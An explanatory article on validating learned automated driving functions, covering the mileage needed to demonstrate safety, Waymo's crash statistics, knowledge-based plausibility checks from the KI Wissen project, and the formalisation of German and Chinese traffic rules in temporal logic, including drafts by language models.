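# Validating learned driving functions with knowledge-based plausibility checks

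## What plausibility checks are, and why test data alone do not show safety

An automated driving function is software that does some or all of the driving. Much of this software is now learned, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on recorded data rather than from instructions a programmer wrote. Validating a learned driving function means finding out whether it behaves acceptably on the road. Engineers can run the function on recorded or live traffic and count its errors. They can also use plausibility checks, which compare its outputs with things known in advance, such as the laws of motion, the traffic code and the shape of the road. Each check tests one output against formalised knowledge and returns a verdict or a degree of violation.

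*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) divides the driving task into perception, situation interpretation, planning and control. Perception turns signals from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects. For instance, a pedestrian detector draws a box around each person in a camera image. Situation interpretation mainly forecasts what each object could do next. Planning uses the objects and forecasts to choose a route and a trajectory (a path with a time attached to every point) for the ego vehicle, which is the automated vehicle being assessed. Control then turns the trajectory into steering, braking and acceleration.

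An end-to-end model merges these stages into one network, which developers train to go from sensor data straight to a trajectory or to driving commands. This makes validation harder, because developers can inspect the objects, forecasts and plan that separate modules produce, but only the final output of a pure end-to-end model. Some developers have such a model report its detected objects as well, but nothing guarantees that the trajectory depends on them. A concept bottleneck, which Wörmann and colleagues describe for image classifiers, does guarantee that the output depends on what the network reports. The network first predicts a fixed set of concepts that people can read, and its last stage receives only those concepts.

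Testing normally starts from a specification. *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock's 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, gives the curtain airbag as an easy case, because engineers can measure its inflation time and fill capacity and can reproduce in a laboratory the temperatures and impacts under which it has to work. A learned pedestrian detector has no comparable specification. Nobody can write down, pixel by pixel, what a pedestrian looks like, which is why developers turned to learning. Labelled examples take the place of the specification, and a test on further labelled examples measures how well the detector agrees with more labels of the same kind.

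The examples also have gaps that more recording will not easily fill. Wörmann and colleagues consider it infeasible to find a real data set in which the ego vehicle is about to collide with another road user, and testers need those scenes most. They also cite Hasan and colleagues, who tested pedestrian detectors across several data sets and found that a carefully trained general-purpose detector could beat the specialised ones. A good score on one benchmark may therefore partly reflect how closely the detector has been fitted to that benchmark.

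Developers limit what a test has to cover by declaring an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which they design the function. Even a narrow domain, such as dry city streets below 50 km/h, contains too many possible scenes to list in practice.

### How many miles would be enough

If nobody can list the scenes, one option is to drive a great deal in traffic and count the failures. Simple arithmetic shows that this works poorly for rare events.

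Let *r* be the probability of a failure in any one mile, and suppose that the miles are independent. The chance of driving *n* miles with no failure is then (1 − *r*)^*n*. For a tester to be 95% confident that the true rate is below *r*, the vehicle must drive enough miles without a failure that a vehicle with rate *r* would do the same only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *r*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *r*). For small *r*, ln(1 − *r*) is very close to −*r*, and ln(0.05) is about −3, which gives the rule of thumb *n* ≈ 3/*r*.

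Kalra and Paddock use the 2013 US traffic death rate, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, as their benchmark. Setting *r* to 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a required distance of 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 vehicles driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

This is a lower bound, because it assumes a perfect run. One death along the way raises the requirement to about 4.74/*r*, or 435 million miles. Harder questions also cost more than the easy one, as these figures from Kalra and Paddock show:

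| Aim of the test (95% confidence) | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the benchmark, with no failures observed | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% better than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

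Injuries and crashes are common enough for a fleet to measure, but deaths are too rare. The mileage in the last row also rises sharply as the improvement shrinks, from 11 billion miles to 215 billion for a vehicle that is 5% better than human drivers on deaths.

The formula also assumes that every mile is a draw from the same distribution, so the vehicle and its use must stay the same throughout. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Jones, 2025) quotes a mailing-list exchange in which Lorenzo Strigini says the argument assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used".

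Software updates break that condition, because strictly each new release starts with zero test miles. Suppose an operator drives ten million miles a month and ships a release every month. If a release completes its ten million miles without a death, the operator can claim with 95% confidence only that it kills fewer than 30 people per 100 million miles, a limit more than 27 times the human rate. Miles driven on old software can count towards a new release if someone can show that the change did not raise the failure rate. Inspection may be enough when the change corrects one constant in hand-written code. But retraining a network can change all of its weights at once, and nobody can tell from the weights which behaviours have changed. Kalra and Paddock similarly concluded that, as the vehicles improve, verifying a change in their performance will take many millions of miles.

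### What the largest driverless fleet has shown

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's 55 test vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By the end of June 2026, its successor, the robotaxi company Waymo, had driven roughly two hundred times as far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta.

Waymo counts 0.67 crashes with any reported injury per million miles, 82% fewer than the 3.77 for human drivers on comparable streets. Its fleet had about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, 95% fewer than the roughly 58 expected of average drivers over the same distance. It also had 93% fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. Among the common crash types, front-to-rear collisions showed the smallest reduction, with 48% fewer injury crashes.

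Waymo did this analysis itself, but the crash counts come from reports that the US road safety regulator requires of all operators and that anyone can download, and the method has appeared in peer-reviewed journals. The injury benchmark may be open to doubt because Waymo raises it to allow for crashes that human drivers never report. The benchmark for airbag deployments has no such correction, and the reduction there is also 82%. The data show that a driverless fleet can injure people far less often than the average driver does on the same city streets, which was an open question in 2016.

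Waymo publishes no separate comparison for deaths, because its mileage is still too small for a statistically significant result. Even with no deaths, its 271 million miles would fall just short of the 275 million that the 3/*r* rule requires for the 2013 national death rate.

The figures also pool every software release since the service began, so a release from last week contributes very little to them. Data are also limited in new cities. In Atlanta, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles with no serious-injury crash, which appears in its tables as a 100% reduction. At the local human rate of 0.22 per million miles, human drivers would have about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about 15% of the time. Results from the other cities make a good result in Atlanta more likely only if one already assumes that performance carries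 over from one city to the next.

The result also applies only to limited driving conditions. The comparison leaves out freeways, where the fleet has few miles so far, and none of the five cities gets much snow. According to analysts cited by Quartz (2026), the vehicles drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped. The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so the data do not show how the fleet compares with sober, attentive drivers.

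Before deploying new software, Waymo evaluates each candidate against acceptance criteria and makes a separate safety argument (its "safety case"). It does not base the release decision on these mileage figures, but uses them afterwards to test whether that process works. This seems the right approach, but the mileage cannot inform the decision to release new software because it is collected after that decision. Nor can a competitor use Waymo's mileage to show that its own new model is safe.

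### What a plausibility check adds

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers need other methods alongside test driving, and listed candidates including simulation, mathematical modelling and scenario tests. Plausibility checks work with all of these because they can be applied to an output from any source.

If perception software reports that a tracked pedestrian covered 20 metres in the last second, no one has to label the scene to know that something is wrong. The same is true of a forecast in which a car turns more sharply than its tyres could hold, or a plan that takes the ego vehicle across a solid line into oncoming traffic. These criteria are data-independent because they come from physics, law or geometry rather than from labelled examples. A plausibility check examines every output, so it can find errors that a crash count misses because they caused no harm.

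Plausibility checks can use several kinds of knowledge, which differ in how far a check can rely on them. Physical laws have no exceptions, but they exclude only what is impossible, so a forecast can obey every law of motion and still be wrong about where a cyclist is going. Traffic rules exclude much more, but they are better suited to checking the ego vehicle's own decisions than to predicting what other people will do. A forecast that an oncoming driver will run a red light may well be correct. Social norms, such as leaving a merging driver some room, are the hardest to write down.

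Rules also conflict. Wörmann and colleagues give the example of an ambulance that needs to get through at an intersection. To make way, a driver may cross a solid line or pass a red light, provided that this endangers nobody. A check that contains only the rule about solid lines would wrongly reject crossing the line. Rejecting an acceptable output is a false alarm. The opposite error is a missed failure, in which the check accepts a dangerous output, for example because no rule covers the situation.

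If a check has a threshold, loosening it usually causes fewer false alarms but more missed failures, so the better setting depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Wörmann and colleagues similarly argue that a detector should report a "free parking" sign only at high confidence, but should report a pedestrian even at lower confidence.

Plausibility checks do not remove the statistical problem. A million accepted outputs support a claim of safety only for the kinds of failure that the check can detect, and only to the extent that its miss rate for those failures is known. Estimating that miss rate also requires data, but less than estimating a death rate, because implausible outputs are far more common than fatal crashes.

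### Knowledge conformity as a research programme: KI Wissen

The German research project KI Wissen ("AI knowledge") worked on checking learned functions against knowledge from January 2021 to December 2023. The automotive supplier Continental led the project. Its partners included the suppliers Bosch and Valeo, the German Aerospace Center, the Federal Highway Research Institute, two Fraunhofer institutes and several engineering firms and AI research centres. Automotive Agentur's *KI Wissen* (2023) lists €17.4 million in funding from the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Climate Action, and Continental's *‘KI Wissen’ Ends With Final Event in Frankfurt* (2024) puts the total budget at more than €25 million.

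The partners wanted to bring traffic regulations, physical principles and social norms into the training and validation of driving functions. They hoped this would help in situations with little data, make the functions more stable when the data contain disturbances, and reduce the amount of training data needed. One sub-project worked on putting knowledge into networks, and another on extracting knowledge from them in a form people can read. A third, on knowledge conformity, set out to build "a plausibility check" that would detect decisions that conflict with formalised knowledge. The fourth tried out the resulting methods together in three use cases.

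"Conformity" is a broad term. The survey by Wörmann and colleagues, which came out of the project, groups five topics under it: uncertainty estimation, causal reasoning, rule conformity, formal verification of networks, and run-time monitoring. Formal verification tries to prove a property of a network for a whole range of inputs, whereas a plausibility check evaluates one output at a time. Uncertainty estimation is useful for gauging how far to trust a network's prediction, but the estimate comes from the learned model itself, so its criterion is not independent of the data. Anyone who reads that a function has passed a "conformity" test therefore needs to know which of these methods was meant.

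Some of the project's harder cases involved traffic law. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *KI-Wissen* describes a deer on a road where overtaking is prohibited, so the vehicle may have to cross a solid centre line, deliberately breaking the rule in a controlled way. The institute's approach combined symbolic rules with learned recognition of the scene. This is sensible, but it affects validation because whether the exception applies now depends on whether a network has recognised the deer.

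Continental reports that the project led to 17 patent filings, 13 of them its own, and held a final event in Frankfurt in March 2024, but gives no figure for how many wrong decisions the plausibility check caught or how many false alarms it raised. *KI Wissen*, the engineering firm e:fs TechHub's final report on its share of the work, describes a causal model of physical relationships that the firm used in training and to trace the causes of wrong decisions, and evaluated on lane changes on multi-lane roads. *Case study KI Wissen*, from fortiss, a research institute in the consortium, claims that combining knowledge with machine learning "significantly improves" safety, data efficiency and interpretability, but gives no numbers. These accounts are good evidence that the methods can be built, but weak evidence of how well a plausibility check performs.

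### One check, three uses

Continental says its plausibility check is meant to improve training, make inferences more reliable and make driving functions safer. The same formalised rule can be used to judge tests before release, guide training or monitor the vehicle as it drives, but the standard the rule must meet differs considerably between these uses.

Before release, an engineer runs the function on recorded drives or in simulation and uses the check to find suspicious outputs. Computing time is plentiful, and the check can use information the vehicle never had, such as exact positions from the simulator or the later part of a recording. A person can look at every alarm, and a false one takes them a few minutes.

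In training, developers can add the degree of violation as a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. Wörmann and colleagues call this a soft constraint, and distinguish it from a hard constraint, which is built into the network's structure and keeps its output within the permitted bounds. A network trained with a soft constraint can still break the rule. The rule also becomes less useful as a test once it has guided training. The network has learned to satisfy the rule as written, with whatever gaps it has, so passing the same check afterwards is weak evidence of good driving in general. Developers hold back part of their data for testing, and it would make sense to hold back some of the rules as well.

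On board, the check becomes a runtime monitor. It must produce a result within a fraction of a second, usually using only the ego vehicle's own sensors, and when it rejects a plan it needs a fallback manoeuvre, such as braking to a stop in lane. A false alarm can cause hard braking with traffic close behind, so a false-alarm rate that is acceptable in a test laboratory may be unacceptable on the road.

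A small example shows how much of such a check is independent of data. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) and the perception software reports a stopped car 35 metres ahead. The rule is that the vehicle must be able to stop in time. Ignoring reaction time, the braking distance is *v*²/(2*a*), where *v* is the speed and *a* is the deceleration. This formula follows from mechanics and does not depend on any data set. The check passes on a dry road with *a* = 8 m/s², where the braking distance is 25 metres, but fails on a wet road with *a* = 5 m/s², where it is 40 metres.

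The check's result therefore depends on the perceived distance of 35 metres and on a friction value, which comes either from earlier braking tests or from a learned estimator while driving. If perception had placed the stopped car at 45 metres, the wet-road plan would have passed. If it had missed the car entirely, the check would have had no obstacle to consider and would have accepted any speed. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault, here in perception, makes both the driving function and its check go wrong.

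## Turning traffic law into rules a computer can check

Section 4(1) of the German road traffic regulations (the StVO) requires drivers "generally" to stay far enough behind the vehicle ahead to stop safely even if it brakes suddenly. Drivers manage well enough with this wording, but before a computer can apply it, someone has to decide which vehicles count as being ahead, how hard each of them can brake, what the driver must do when another car cuts into the gap, and which exceptions "generally" allows.

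### From statute to formula

In *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020) made these decisions for a set of German motorway rules in four steps.

First, they extracted the rules from legal sources. Besides the StVO, they used the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic (the treaty behind many national traffic codes), court decisions, a legal commentary and advice from lawyers. The StVO alone was not enough because its wording is deliberately loose, so that courts can judge cases in which evidence is missing.

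Second, they restated each rule in precise everyday language, including the situations in which it applies. One paragraph of law can become several rules. Section 4(1), for example, became two because it covers both following distance and braking without good reason. Lawyers can review these sentences, which is probably their best chance to catch a mistake, since few of them read formal logic.

Third, they defined predicates, which are precise yes-or-no statements about a traffic scene. Two vehicles are "in the same lane" if some lane on the map contains part of both, so a car with one wheel over the line counts as in two lanes. One vehicle is "in front of" another if its rear bumper is further along the road than the other's front bumper. A vehicle is "in congestion" if at least three vehicles ahead in its lane are moving at 10 km/h or less. The first two definitions need only geometry and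 a map, but the third also needs someone to choose the minimum number of vehicles and their maximum speed.

Fourth, they combined the predicates into formulas of temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold at which times. The formulas use the ordinary connectives ∧ (and), ∨ (or), ¬ (not) and ⇒ (if, then), together with temporal operators:

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
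|---|---|---|
| G *a* | *a* holds at every moment from now on | The vehicle keeps to the speed limit |
| F *a* | *a* holds at some later moment | The vehicle reaches its destination |
| *a* U *b* | *a* holds until *b* becomes true | The vehicle slows down until the pedestrian is on the pavement |
| X *a* | *a* holds at the next time step | The stop line is no longer ahead |
| P *a* | *a* held at the previous time step | The other car was not cutting in |
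| O *a* | *a* held at least once in the past | The vehicle stood still before the stop line |

*Formal methods to comply with rules of the road in autonomous driving* (Mehdipour, Althoff and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three kinds of temporal logic. Linear temporal logic handles only the order of events. Metric temporal logic adds time limits, so that O[0, 3 s] means "at least once in the last three seconds". Signal temporal logic also handles real-valued quantities such as speed. Maierhofer and colleagues chose metric temporal logic.

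### The safe-distance rule, piece by piece

Their rule for following distance, which they label R_G1, looks like this with the names shortened:

G( same lane ∧ in front ∧ ¬O[0, 3 s]( cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in) ) ⇒ safe distance )

In the formula, "cut-in ∧ P(¬cut-in)" is true only at the moment a cut-in begins, when the other car is cutting in but was not doing so one time step earlier. O[0, 3 s] is true if such a moment occurred in the last three seconds, and the ¬ in front negates this. The left side of the arrow is therefore true for a car that is ahead in the ego vehicle's lane and did not start cutting in during the last three seconds. The gap to such a car must be larger than a safe distance, which depends on both vehicles' speeds and braking limits and on the ego vehicle's reaction time. G means that the rule must hold at every moment, and the check runs separately for every other vehicle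 within sensor range.

The grace period is there for fairness. Without it, the ego vehicle would break the rule whenever somebody else squeezed in ahead of it.

Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) when a car doing a steady 25 m/s starts to move over from the next lane, 22 metres ahead. The ego vehicle brakes gently, at 1 m/s², until the speeds match. With the parameters that Maierhofer and colleagues used (a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, and maximum braking of 10 m/s² for the ego vehicle and 10.5 m/s² for the other car), the evaluation runs as follows:

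| Time | Car ahead in lane | Cut-in began in last 3 s | Gap | Safe distance | R_G1 at this moment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | no | no | – | – | true (does not apply) |
| 2 s | yes | yes | 22.0 m | 24.2 m | true (grace period) |
| 3 s | yes | yes | 17.5 m | 21.0 m | true (grace period) |
| 4 s | yes | yes | 14.0 m | 17.8 m | true (grace period) |
| 5 s | yes | yes | 11.5 m | 14.8 m | true (grace period) |
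| 6 s | yes | no | 10.0 m | 11.8 m | false |
| 7 s | yes | no | 9.5 m | 9.0 m | true |

One false entry makes the whole formula false, so the check reports a violation even though the gap was adequate a second later. If the ego vehicle had braked at 1.25 m/s² instead, it would have passed the check, because it would have matched the other car's speed by the sixth second with a gap of 12 metres, more than the 9 metres required.

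The example also shows two ways R_G1 can miss a failure. First, the formula requires nothing of the ego vehicle during the three-second grace period. The vehicle could accelerate towards the other car for two seconds and still pass if it restored the distance in time, so another check has to cover this period. Second, noisy measurements can restart the grace period. The cut-in predicate is true only while the other car straddles the line and points towards the ego vehicle's lane. If that car stays on the line and its measured heading fluctuates, the predicate switches off and on, and each switch back on starts a new grace period. The rule could then stay suspended for a car that has been there for half a minute.

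### Verdicts and robustness values

R_G1 returns only true or false. A drive that misses the safe distance by two metres for a second gets the same result as one that ends about ten centimetres from the other car's bumper. Metric and signal temporal logic can also return a robustness value, which measures how far a trajectory is from the boundary between satisfying and violating the rule. The value is positive if the trajectory satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it.

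The calculation follows the structure of the formula. For the safe-distance predicate, the value is the actual gap minus the safe distance. "Not" flips the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two values, and "or" takes the larger. G takes the smallest value over time, because the rule must hold at every moment. In the table above, the rule applies only at six seconds, where the value is −1.8 metres, and at seven seconds, where it is +0.5 metres, so the robustness of the drive is −1.8 metres. With the harder braking it would be about +3 metres.

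An engineer can use such values to sort a thousand passing drives and look first at the ones that only just passed. But the minimum discards duration, so a shortfall of 1.8 metres scores the same whether it lasts one second or ten minutes. The values can also have different units, so being two metres too close can't be compared with being two metres per second too fast until someone chooses a scale for each, which adds another judgement to the check.

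*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) recommends robustness values, which measure the margin by which a rule is met or broken, for laws with vague wording, such as the duty to keep a "sufficient" distance. The margin helps with such laws, but it has to be measured from a threshold that the law does not specify.

### Putting numbers on vague words

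Court decisions are the most authoritative source of thresholds. German law allows a driver to overtake only at a "substantially higher" speed than the other vehicle. Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020), in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, found a ruling that set the minimum speed difference for trucks at 10 km/h. They applied it to cars as well because they found no other figure. A Chinese driving standard recommends a difference of 15 km/h for overtaking.

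Where no ruling sets a threshold, experts choose one. German drivers may pass a queue on its right at a "slightly higher speed", which Maierhofer and colleagues set at less than 20 km/h faster. They count braking as unnecessary if it is harder than 2 m/s² with no vehicle ahead, or more than 2 m/s² harder than the vehicle in front while the gap is still safe. They cite a legal commentary for both rules but list all their thresholds together as "user-defined", so a reader cannot tell which numbers have legal backing. Salem, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *An Ontology-based Approach Toward Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving*, argue that developers should write down every such assumption and link it to its source, because an unstated assumption is hard to find when it later turns out to be wrong. For thresholds, adding a source column to the table could be enough.

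The printed definition of unnecessary braking contains a logical error. It joins "the vehicle is decelerating" to the remaining conditions with an implication where it needs an "and". An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so on a literal reading every vehicle that is not decelerating is braking unnecessarily. The software evidently used a different formula, since 95% of the vehicles in the authors' test passed this rule, but anyone who copies the printed version will reproduce the error.

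The remaining option is to take the threshold from observed driving. Chinese law says that a vehicle changing lanes must not affect vehicles driving normally in the lane it enters. To turn "affect" into a distance, *No driver, No Regulation* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) examined lane changes in AD4CHE, a set of aerial recordings of congested Chinese motorways. Yu and colleagues selected cases with another vehicle up to 30 metres behind in the target lane and compared the gap with how much that vehicle slowed down. Most drivers changed lanes with a gap of 14 to 20 metres, and within that range most of the following vehicles slowed by less than 0.35 m/s². They therefore set the minimum gap at 14 metres. They also limited driving on the lane line to six seconds, because 99.92% of the recorded lane changes took no longer than that.

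Observation suits this rule better than most because the law refers to the effect on other drivers, and their braking is a fair measure of that effect. The 14-metre threshold is still unreliable at higher speeds because it comes from slow, dense traffic, and at 100 km/h a car covers 14 metres in half a second. Yu and colleagues tested the finished rule on the same recordings and found few lane-change violations, as expected for a threshold fitted to those drivers.

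If a legal term sets a minimum standard of safety, as "sufficient distance" does, observed driving is a poor guide to its meaning, because the rule exists partly to correct what drivers do. For such terms, I expect a safety assessor to prefer a court ruling, then a documented expert judgement, and to accept thresholds from traffic data only as a check on the other two.

### Trying the rules on recorded traffic

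Recorded human driving is the first test of a formal rule on real scenes. Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on the trajectories of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting several seconds. Nearly all came from highD, a collection of drone recordings of German motorways.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance (R_G1) | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
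| Not driving faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Not impeding the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| No stopping | 100% |
| No reversing or U-turns | 100% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All of these together | 36.6% |

The perfect scores show only that these three rules raised no false alarms on ordinary traffic. No vehicle in the recordings stopped, turned round or got into a situation that called for an emergency lane, so the test cannot show whether the rules would catch a driver who reversed on the motorway. An "if-then" formula is true whenever its "if" part is false, so vehicles passed the emergency-lane rule even though it never applied to them.

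The violation rates of the separate rules add up to about 65%, and the bottom row shows that 63% of the vehicles broke at least one rule, so hardly any vehicle can have broken two. Presumably drivers follow too closely when they are stuck in traffic and speed when the road is clear.

Esterle and colleagues replayed a German and a Chinese merging scene from another public data set, INTERACTION. About 1% of vehicles in the German scene and just over 2% in the Chinese one broke the zipper rule, under which vehicles from two merging lanes take turns. Drivers were too close to the vehicle ahead for about 8% of the time in Germany and 4% in China, and roughly one lane change in four left too little room for the vehicle behind. The following-distance figures are not comparable with the 37% of vehicles that failed R_G1, because they are shares of time, while the 37% counts every vehicle with at least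 one lapse.

The denominator matters even more in *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022), which found that about 90% of vehicles at two German intersections obeyed the stop-sign rule. Most of those vehicles never passed a stop sign, so compliance among the ones that did must have been far lower. To cover situations that recordings lack, Maierhofer and colleagues also built test scenes by hand for every rule, including one in which a car runs a red light. Building such scenes is the only direct way to find out whether a rule detects the violations it should.

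### What 111 rules taught one project

The largest of these efforts involved a car manufacturer, a law firm, the software company BTC Embedded Systems and the German Aerospace Center. Lukas Westhofen and colleagues describe it in the *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms* (Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer, 2022). The partners found over 160 provisions of the StVO that matter for motorway driving, and formalised 111 of them. Most of the others only define terms.

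The rules needed more than 600 terms. The team treated half as things a perception system can observe directly, such as "vehicle", and defined the other half from those. Fewer than 60 terms could not be fully defined, about half of them because the legal concept is vague. Because many rules share terms, these gaps left 38% of the formalised rules incomplete. The team then tested 26 rules in simulated scenes, checking that each could detect both compliance and violation.

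Westhofen and colleagues handled vagueness by writing each rule twice, once to detect clear compliance and once to detect clear violation. In Section 4(1), for example, "generally" exempts vehicles in a convoy and, less clearly, vehicles just moving off after a stop. The compliance version exempts only convoys, so it requires a large enough gap even at low speed. The violation version also exempts anything slower than 10 m/s. A car driving at 8 m/s too close to the one ahead satisfies neither version, so the result is "undecided" and a person has to review it. That seems more honest than forcing a verdict, although an on-board monitor would still need a default for such cases.

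The hardest problem they met, which they call the congruence problem, is that the lawyer, the engineer and the finished system must all mean the same thing by the same word. In their example, a lawyer takes "vehicle" to include trams, but an engineer trains the perception network only on images of wheeled road vehicles. The car then drives too close to a tram even though the distance rule is written correctly. Reviewing the formula would not reveal this error, because it lies in what the network has learned to classify as a vehicle.

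### When many drivers break a rule

If 37% of drivers violate a safe-distance rule, the rule may be formalised incorrectly or the drivers may be following too closely. Esterle and colleagues suggest that a violation rate close to 100% probably points to an error in the formalisation, and replaying recordings helped them find mistakes in their predicates. A lower rate is weak evidence of such an error on its own, since drivers also break precise rules. For example, 22% of the highD vehicles broke speed limits, which are about as precise as law gets.

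Varying the thresholds to see how much the result changes is more informative. Maierhofer and colleagues assumed a reaction time of 0.3 seconds, which is plausible for a computer but short for the human drivers they tested. Esterle and colleagues used one second. For two vehicles travelling at 108 km/h, with the braking limits unchanged, the longer reaction time raises the safe distance from 11 to 32 metres. R_G1 was therefore lenient towards these drivers, and people following too closely explains the high failure rate better than an overly strict formula does.

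The stop-sign rule requires a standstill of three seconds within a metre of the line. The law requires a stop, but the researchers chose the three-second figure, and a driver who stops for one second would fail because of it. Most of the offenders in the recordings, though, rolled through slowly without stopping, which is a breach under any threshold. Some stopped on the line or just beyond it, and whether a check should flag them depends on its purpose.

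Some rules give useless verdicts even when they are formalised faithfully. Chinese law sets a minimum speed of 110 km/h for the innermost lane of a motorway with three or more lanes. Yu and colleagues encoded this as written, and their monitor flagged a driver doing 58 km/h in congested traffic who could hardly have gone faster.

The best evidence would come from showing lawyers a sample of flagged and passing scenes without telling them which were which. None of these studies reports doing that. Developers should also avoid adjusting a rule until most drivers pass, because the rule would then describe average driving, which the learned function already does.

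### Exceptions, ranked rules and the stopped van

Many apparent violations are lawful exceptions. Esterle and colleagues put these into the "if" part of the rule. German law forbids passing on the right, except in dense traffic, in acceleration lanes, where lanes diverge, and on non-motorway roads in built-up areas. The rule therefore begins "if none of these holds". The printed formula ends with "not built-up or motorway" but omits the brackets needed around those words. By convention, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the formula as printed bans passing on the right on every motorway, even in dense traffic.

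Other researchers use logics designed to handle exceptions. In the same workshop volume, Bhuiyan and colleagues encode Queensland's overtaking rules in defeasible deontic logic, a logic of duties and permissions in which a specific rule can override a general one. But nobody can list every exception in advance. *A Legal Logic Programming Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (Sartor and Wyner, 2025), which works with the British Highway Code, therefore distinguishes written exceptions, such as those for emergency vehicles, from mitigating circumstances that arise on the spot. In this design, the vehicle can give an unlisted reason for breaking a rule, and a separate validator, acting as a police officer or judge would, decides whether to accept it. Keeping the validator separate is important because a driving function that could excuse its own violations would make the check worthless.

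Rulebooks, which Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed in 2019, rank rules by importance for cases in which the vehicle cannot satisfy them all. The planner compares its options on the highest-ranked rule first and uses lower-ranked rules only to break ties, so it violates a lower-ranked rule when it must to satisfy a higher one.

Take a van that has stopped in the ego vehicle's lane, on a road with a solid centre line and one car approaching from the other direction. Suppose the rulebook has four rules, in this order:

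| Option | 1. No collision | 2. Safe gap to oncoming traffic | 3. Stay off the solid line | 4. Do not stand in the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait behind the van | kept | kept | kept | broken |
| Cross the line at once | kept | broken | broken | kept |
| Let the oncoming car pass, then cross | kept | kept | broken | kept |

Rule 2 eliminates crossing at once. Of the other two options, waiting does better on rule 3, so the ego vehicle stands behind the van until somebody moves it. Most people would consider this wrong. If rules 3 and 4 are swapped, the vehicle lets the oncoming car pass and then drives round the van. But with the same ranking it would also cross the solid line to get past a queue at a red light, because standing in the queue breaks a rule that now outranks the one against crossing the line.

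No ordering of these four rules handles both scenes. Rule 3 needs an exception saying that the line does not apply when a stationary obstacle blocks the lane and the oncoming lane is clear for long enough. With that exception, letting the oncoming car pass and then crossing the line breaks no rule. A ranked list would record the same crossing as a justified violation, so anyone who judges a driving function by counting violations needs to know which approach was used.

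As with the deer on the no-overtaking road, whether the exception applies depends on perception, which here has to tell a parked van from one waiting in traffic. Thirty seconds without movement might be enough to identify the van as parked, but that adds another threshold. The ranking may also need to change for another country.

### Translation by language model

Experts wrote all of these formulas by hand, which is slow, but large language models can produce a first draft. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024), which was partly funded through KI Wissen, gives a model an instruction, a list of permitted operators and two worked examples, each with the reasoning spelled out. The model splits a new rule into parts, translates each part into metric temporal logic and joins the results. A parser then checks the formula's grammar, and a person accepts or edits it.

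A parser cannot detect a grammatical formula that has the wrong meaning, and one of the two worked examples contains such a formula. The English rule requires a vehicle to signal "beforehand for t seconds" before overtaking, and the formula given for it is G( overtake ⇒ P[0, t] turn signal ). Manas and colleagues define P as "at some past moment" within the interval, which is broader than the definition Maierhofer and colleagues use. Under the broader definition, a single blink satisfies the formula, although the English rule requires continuous signalling. A model that learns from this example may well repeat the error in other rules about duration.

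Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, measured error rates. They took twenty rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line and asked the model GPT-4.1 to turn them into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. They compared three methods:

| Method | Correct translations | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, with 19 worked examples | 60% | 40% |
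| Simplified "Logical English", with 19 worked examples | 55% | 45% |
| Original wording, with a four-stage instruction and no examples | 75% | 25% |

The four-stage instruction has the model identify who may do what and when, describe the traffic scene that the rule assumes, map both to predicates, and then write out the result. This resembles the manual procedure, with the scene description partly replacing the restatement for lawyers. The model formalised 15 of 20 rules correctly with this instruction, against 12 with the original wording and examples, a difference that could easily be chance. The 95% confidence interval for 15 out of 20 runs from about 51% to 91%. GPT-4.1 is also well behind the best models of late 2026, so current error rates may be much lower. Even with a 5% error rate, though, a developer who formalised 111 rules would have to find five or six wrong ones without knowing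 which they were.

One of their translations, which is relevant to the stopped van, prohibits crossing a solid white line to overtake in the oncoming lane if both vehicles are "driving on" the same lane. Whether a parked van is "driving on" a lane depends on how someone programs that predicate, so a programmer ends up deciding a legal question of some importance. The model may also invent new predicates when the 60 supplied ones do not fit, and the authors leave reviewing these to future work. If no part of the vehicle's software computes an invented predicate, a prohibition that depends on it will never take effect.

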